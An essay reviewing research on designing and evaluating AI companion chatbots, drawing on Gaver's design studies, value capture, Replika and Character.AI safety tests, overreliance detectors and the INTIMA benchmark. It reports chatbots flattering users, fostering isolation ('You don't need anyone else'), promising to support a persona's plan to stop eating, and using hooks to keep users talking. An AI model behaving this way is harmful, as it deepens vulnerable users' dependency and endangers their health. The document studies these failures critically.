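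*The Drift Table* (Gaver, Bowers and colleagues, 2004) describes a coffee table with a porthole 10 centimeters wide, through which people watch aerial photographs of England and Wales slide past. Weight on one side of the table makes the view drift that way, at no more than about 50 kilometers an hour. The designers considered adding maps, a quick way to reach a chosen place, and a way to ring payphones in the area on view. They rejected all three, partly because such features would encourage people to use the table for practical tasks.

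Three flatmates in London kept the table for six weeks and soon gave themselves tasks. One spent a working day steering toward a friend's garden near Nottingham, using a metal container full of stones that he called "the engine". Gaver and colleagues had expected more aimless wandering. They concluded that play does involve tasks, but that people set these for their own pleasure. People can therefore use a product with no task for purposes of their own, and a companion's user may likewise want something specific from a given conversation.

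One flatmate lost interest in the table because it was so slow, while another came to like it for the same reason. Averaging their ratings would hide this disagreement. In *Staying open to interpretation*, Sengers and Gaver (2006) argue that several competing interpretations of a system can usefully coexist, and that designers who stop assuming one interpretation is authoritative should evaluate the system differently.

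In practice, this means collecting accounts from people who notice different things, which Gaver calls "polyphonic assessment" in *Cultural Commentators*. His group had film-makers document how households lived with prototypes, and gave two screenwriters the photographs and notes that one volunteer had made about her home life. The screenwriters turned these into an unflattering sketch of a fictional woman, and correctly guessed which part of London the volunteer lived in.

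Someone could assess a companion in this way by talking to the user, the user's sister and a therapist. The sister might mention that the user no longer calls her, which wouldn't appear in the chat log. But a company can't learn from these accounts how common a problem is, and there's no rule for what to do when they conflict.

### A product without a task can still fail

Gaver, Bowers and colleagues also built a system that clearly failed, the Home Health Monitor, which they describe in *Anatomy of a Failure*. It used sensors around a couple's flat to guess the mood of the household, and each morning it printed a comment, such as "work is a natural form of relaxation". The researchers hoped that half-accurate comments would make the couple think about their life at home, but for three months the couple mostly found them either obvious or wrong.

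The researchers compared this with their more successful designs and found four signs of success that were missing:

- People keep using the thing, show it to friends and are sorry to give it back.
- They compare it to other experiences they love.
- They fit it into their daily routine.
- They go on finding something new in it.

These signs are useful for detecting a boring product but would be a poor way to detect a harmful companion, because someone who talks to a chatbot every night, arranges their evenings around it and dreads losing it would show at least two of them. Gaver and colleagues treat regret at the end of a trial as a good sign, but in the steering trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations was part of the evidence for dependency.

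### When a measure changes what people want

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a problem that could affect both the users of AI companions and the companies that make them. Value capture happens when people with rich, subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over their decisions. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to be healthier and ends up caring mainly about the step count.

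In value capture, a person's aim shifts toward the score, so they may no longer notice that anything has gone wrong. This differs from overoptimization, where the score diverges from an unchanged aim. The user of an AI companion could come to judge the friendship by a streak of daily chats. A team that set out to relieve loneliness could, after years of weekly tests, talk only about retention. The usual advice to choose a better measure would then be harder to follow, because the people choosing would have come to care about the old one.

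Nguyen accepts scores in games. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), he argues that players adopt a simple goal for the sake of the struggle and drop it when the game ends. The flatmate steering toward Nottingham did much the same. But daily chats have no set end, so there is no natural point to drop the goal. Numbers can also help people, and someone who resolves to call one friend a week may be better off for counting. The worry seems strongest when a company picks the number and profits when it goes up.

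*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI companion can change its user's goals. Alignment researchers usually assume that a person's goals are stable and exist before the person meets the system, so they only have to check whether the system serves those goals. The paper calls for socioaffective alignment, which means aligning a system with human goals while taking into account how the system and the user's social and psychological life affect each other.

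In a hypothetical example, a user rates an evening with friends 8 out of 10 and an evening with a companion 6. After six months spent mostly with the companion, friends seem like hard work, and the user now rates them 5 and the companion 7. The new ratings favor staying in with the companion every night, even though each of those evenings is two points worse than an evening with friends by the old ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives, which is a change in the same direction.

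It isn't obvious whether users' earlier or later ratings should count. The earlier ones shouldn't always take precedence, because people also outgrow their friends for good reasons. A company could at least ask new users what they would be sorry to see happen, such as losing touch with a brother, and check later whether it has happened. This would still rely on users' own reports, but ones made before the companion could influence them.

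### Should anyone build them?

Some critics think certain companions shouldn't exist, so better measures wouldn't resolve their objection. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this case against robot pets for older people in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). He argues that owners benefit much from such a pet only if they delude themselves about the real nature of their relationship with it. He also argues that people have a weak duty to see the world accurately, so it is wrong to make products that depend on the delusion or encourage it.

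Sparrow's objection would stand even if every owner became happier, so no trial of wellbeing could refute it. Sherry Turkle's objection is easier to test. Turkle studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, and her book *Alone Together* (2011) draws on years of watching children and older people with sociable robots. She worries that people will get used to undemanding company and lose patience with the demands of friends. The trial that compared a chatbot with texting another student gives this worry some support, since the students responded in kind less often to the chatbot.

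Russell Blackford (2012) replied to Sparrow in *Robots and Reality* that people indulge in mild sentimentality all the time and can still be generally committed to the truth. Users may also not be deluded at all. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) quote a man who knew Replika wasn't human but wanted it to act as if it were. He told it that his wife had been unfaithful, and when it responded by asking about his name, he angrily demanded that it pretend to be human for once.

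Defenders can also point out that a housebound person may have nobody else to talk to. Robert and Linda Sparrow's *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) anticipated this defence, arguing that robots in care homes would probably reduce the human contact residents get. If that is right, companions could help cause the isolation that seems to justify using them.

Sparrow's argument is strongest against products that claim to have feelings or to need the user. It barely applies to a fantasy innkeeper whom everyone treats as fiction. So it supports restricting what companions say about themselves more than it supports banning all companions.

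Hiniker, Chen and colleagues take a middle position in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*. They accept that a therapy chatbot may need some rapport with its user, but think designers should never create attachment for its own sake. They list seven ways chatbots exploit people's urge to look after relationships: starting arguments, isolating the user, faking intimacy, endlessly extending the conversation, begging for care, flattering, and making users doubt their own judgment. One user said that arguing with the chatbot quickly used up their free messages, and they then had to pay to continue.

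The examples come from interviews and diaries of people in romantic relationships with AI, the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's conversations with Character.AI personas. Hiniker and colleagues didn't count how often each pattern occurs. They explain how a company could make money from each one, but this doesn't show that any company intended it. Their recommendations include regular tests for manipulation and unhealthy attachment, designed to find failures rather than measure success.

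### Simulating vulnerable users

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika with nine simulated users. Eight of these personas were a man and a woman for each of four conditions, which were depression, an anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and an eating disorder. The ninth was a male "incel", a member of an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. A clinical psychologist chose the most believable description of each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then played the personas, which scored in the severe or clinical range on standard questionnaires for their conditions.

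Each persona had its own paid Replika account with a boyfriend or girlfriend companion. Because companion apps often treat new users differently, each persona had about 40 friendly exchanges before going through nine risky scenarios of up to 15 turns each. Four scenarios were specific to the persona's condition, and five were the same for every persona. A second program scored every message on how well it fitted the character and scenario, and asked for up to two rewrites if the score was below 0.8. GPT-5 labeled each of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful or not.

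| Persona | Harmful replies | Worst scenario specific to the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | 26.6% | Making up for eating, and fear of others' judgment (62.5% each) |
| PTSD | 14.5% | Substance use (56.2%) |
| Depression | 11.6% | Withdrawing from people (46.9%) |
| Incel | 7.5% | Violent fantasy (31.2%) |
| Anxiety disorder | 7.3% | None (0% in all four) |

Juneja and Lomidze report an overall rate of 15.2%, though their figures for the personas work out to 14.2%. Character.AI did worse in the same test, at 35.7%.

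Replika was rarely hostile. It supported or echoed the user in 91% of its replies and set a boundary in only 1.4%. This was usually fine, but when a persona announced a risky plan, about two-thirds of the replies were harmful. When one persona felt guilty about eating and planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika promised to support the plan.

The results for depression suggest that Replika handles the most obvious danger best. It gave no harmful replies in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts. When a persona was withdrawing from other people, nearly half the replies were harmful, including "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." A filter that looks for talk of suicide would miss that reply.

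The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Each persona-specific scenario produced at most a few dozen replies. GPT-5's harm labels matched human ones in 86.8% of the 250 exchanges that the researchers checked, but if about 15% of those replies were harmful, a program that called every reply harmless would have matched about 85% of the time. The finding that the chatbots agreed too much with users is more reliable than any single percentage, especially since it also appeared on Character.AI.

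The simulated users can't show what happens to a real person afterward. They were also built to stay in character, so they couldn't take good advice even if Replika gave it. And 40 friendly messages are a poor guide to a relationship that lasts a year.

### Looking for overreliance in real conversations

Nguyen and colleagues studied real users instead. Researchers who study decision aids can clearly test for overreliance by checking whether a person followed the machine's bad advice. Emotional support has no wrong answer to check in this way, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't want to set a limit on hours of use. They define overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy.

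The Taxonomy of Relational Risks, drawn from published research, has one list of 14 things users say or do that may indicate overreliance and another of 35 possible harms. Keeping the lists separate lets researchers check whether signs of overreliance occur alongside harms. Five annotators applied both lists to 114 conversation histories that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika.

The researchers then tested whether three open models could find the 14 behaviors. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged messages that were correct) and recall R (the share of real cases found):

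F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Behavior | Times seen | Histories | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing one's private life | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treating the AI as a real companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Letting it judge one's feelings | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Distress when it doesn't play its role | 42 | 8 | 0.77 |
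| Catching emotions from it | 32 | 9 | 0.91 |
| Distress about the attachment | 27 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Making it part of one's identity | 26 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Distress after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 | 0.78 |
| Saying that only it can meet a need | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Feeling less alone | 7 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Not needing to talk to others | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At least one of the behaviors appeared in 63% of the histories, but in only 10% of users' messages. Five histories contained 61% of the messages with these behaviors, so a company that looked only at the average user would miss most of the problem. Harms appeared in 12 histories (10.5%).

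No model detected any cases of the last two behaviors. These are the closest to what people fear most from companions, that users will drop their friends and be unable to stop using the app. The data contained almost no examples, partly because the histories were short. Among the 63 people whose data included times, half had histories that covered about two and a half hours or less. Compulsive use would be easier to detect in months of records of when someone opens the app.

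The other scores would also be lower in a real app. The researchers tested the models on sets in which one message in five showed the behavior, but in the actual conversations most of the behaviors are far rarer. The precision of a detector depends on how common its target is:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Here r is the recall, f is the share of innocent messages that the detector wrongly flags, and p is the share of messages that really show the behavior. For letting the AI judge one's feelings, the detector's F1 was 0.93. If precision and recall were both 0.93 with p at 0.2, f would be about 1.75%. In the full set of conversations, p was 87 out of 12,726, or about 0.7%. With the same r and f, precision would drop to about 27%, so nearly three flags in four would be wrong. The true precision may be higher, because half of the innocent test messages showed other behaviors on the list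 and were deliberately hard to tell apart.

Nguyen and colleagues warn about this and suggest matching the response to the strength of the evidence. If someone keeps asking the AI to judge their feelings, it could first ask for their own view, which does little damage if the detector is wrong. Ending the conversation or alerting someone else would need much stronger evidence. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that monitoring people's most private conversations for months is itself a risk, particularly if the company uses the results to increase engagement.

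The link between reliance and harm is partly a matter of definition, because dependence on the AI is on the first list and "dependency" is also the second most common harm. Some of the other harms are debatable. The annotators recorded a harm when a woman became distressed because the chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist and she couldn't afford one, but the advice was reasonable. "Feeling less alone" is on the list of warning signs, although it's also what these products are meant to provide. The researchers don't treat any one behavior as harmful by itself.

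They also left out 41 histories that consisted only of role-play, because a character's words may not reflect the user's feelings. That was sensible, but it removed about a quarter of the material, and role-play is a very common way of using Character.AI.

### INTIMA

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built the *INTIMA* benchmark, the quickest of the three tests to run, from 53 detailed Reddit posts about companionship with AI. They identified 31 themes in the posts, such as naming the chatbot, grieving, and preferring the chatbot to people. Language models then wrote messages for each theme, 368 in total. The tested model answers each message once, and another model, Qwen-3, rates how strongly the answer encourages companionship or maintains a boundary. One boundary label, for answers that send the user to other people, draws on Turkle's work.

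All four models in the 2025 test encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to refuse a human role when users talked about love or friendship, but it set few boundaries when they revealed that they were vulnerable. OpenAI's o3-mini set more boundaries with vulnerable users. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models set fewer boundaries when users need them most, which fits Claude's results better than o3-mini's.

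The labels also depend on a judgment about what makes a reply good. INTIMA can count a follow-up question as a way of keeping the user talking, even when the question helps the user think. One reply isn't enough to tell which it is. If the next ten replies also end in questions and the user has said twice that they need to sleep, it is much clearer that the questions are a way of keeping the user talking.

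*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) uses the same labels on simulated users' disclosures, with three judges instead of one. The three judges each gave a different rating in only about 1.6% of cases. Using three judges makes the ratings less dependent on one model's quirks, but three language models could still make the same mistakes about what a good friend would say.

A model could pass all three tests and still harm people slowly. None of the tests measures a user's life outside the chat, and only Nguyen and colleagues' test includes real users. Companies would still need months-long trials to find out whether users see less of their friends.

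### Goodbyes and breaks

The simplest design change is to let people leave when they say goodbye. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people left soonest after a plain farewell, though the researchers didn't measure whether anyone was better off a month later. A company that trains on users' replies could make plain farewells more likely by leaving the system's answers to goodbyes out of its training labels, so that training no longer counts "Sleep well!" as a failure.

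Breaks, such as XiaoIce's timeout and the reminders some laws require, are less promising. They can interrupt an all-night chat, but attachment also grows in conversations of a few minutes a day.

It may matter more whether users can leave a product alone without causing problems. The Drift Table moved so slowly that its users could set a course, go to the cinema and check on it afterward, and nothing went wrong if they forgot about it. A companion could work the same way if it never mentioned how long the user had been away. The evidence from the table comes from only a few flatmates, but developers could easily test the idea in a companion app by randomly turning such remarks off.

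Hiniker and colleagues suggest a "hive mind", in which a team of chatbots serves each user so that no single one becomes the companion. They noticed that people felt less attached after an update changed a chatbot's personality, though the change also upset them. Starting with a team might avoid the upset, because the user would have no single companion to lose. Hiniker and colleagues offer the idea for discussion and report no test of it.

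### Character.AI puts structure back

In the largest change so far, Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025, that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day, then gradually less. In late November it introduced Stories, a guided form of interactive fiction in which the user picks characters, a genre and a premise, then makes choices as the plot unfolds.

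Stories has some of the structure that open-ended chat lacks. A plot can end, which gives the user a natural place to stop. The user's choices concern what happens to the characters, so there is less room for a teenager to confide in one of them. It's also clearer that the characters and events are fictional. But the company still has no test of whether a story was good for the person reading it.

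The change also depends on knowing who is under 18. Character.AI planned to combine its own age-estimation software with outside services, and both can make mistakes. A 15-year-old misclassified as an adult keeps the old product, and an adult misclassified as a child may have to provide identification to get a companion back. Teenagers can also move to another app with fewer safeguards. Those who had grown attached to their companions lost them within a month, much as Replika's users did in 2023, although the teenagers had a warning.

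Character.AI's announcements gave no figures on how the change affected teenagers' loneliness, sleep or use of other chatbots. Researchers could have estimated these effects by comparing users just under 18 with users just over it. The two groups would be much alike, but only the younger one lost open-ended chat. If the 17-year-olds then slept more or saw more of their friends than the 18-year-olds, the change would be the most likely reason. The app probably had enough users of those ages for researchers to detect even a small effect.

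### Optimizing less hard

Adults still get open-ended chat, and for them a company can limit how strongly it optimizes. Meta's ceiling on reward-model win rates is one such limit. For an app that picks the best of N candidate replies, the limit can simply be N. The distance d in the overoptimization formula of Gao and colleagues then follows from N alone:

d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Selecting from four candidates moves the chatbot a distance d of about 0.80 from its original behavior, and selecting from 16 moves it about 1.35. A company can therefore limit this distance in advance by choosing the number of candidates.

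A limit of this kind controls how far the system moves, but not in which direction. In the earlier example of goodbyes, choosing among only four candidates still made hooks more than three times as common. If the reward model gives high scores to the wrong replies, optimizing less reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Hiniker and colleagues would go further and never optimize for engagement or attachment. A company could also combine the limit with a minimal criterion, such as a ban on begging.

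The best measured result comes from a different kind of cap, Lu and colleagues' activation capping, which cut harmful replies by more than half in their tests. They didn't try it on a commercial companion.

Juneja and Lomidze suggest using their harm classifier in training, so that the companion learns to avoid the replies it flags. This might well remove the worst replies, such as the promise to help someone starve. But the classifier would then be one more stand-in measure, and the companion could learn to write harmful replies that the classifier misses. A company that did this would need a separate test, never used in training, to find out whether users were any safer.
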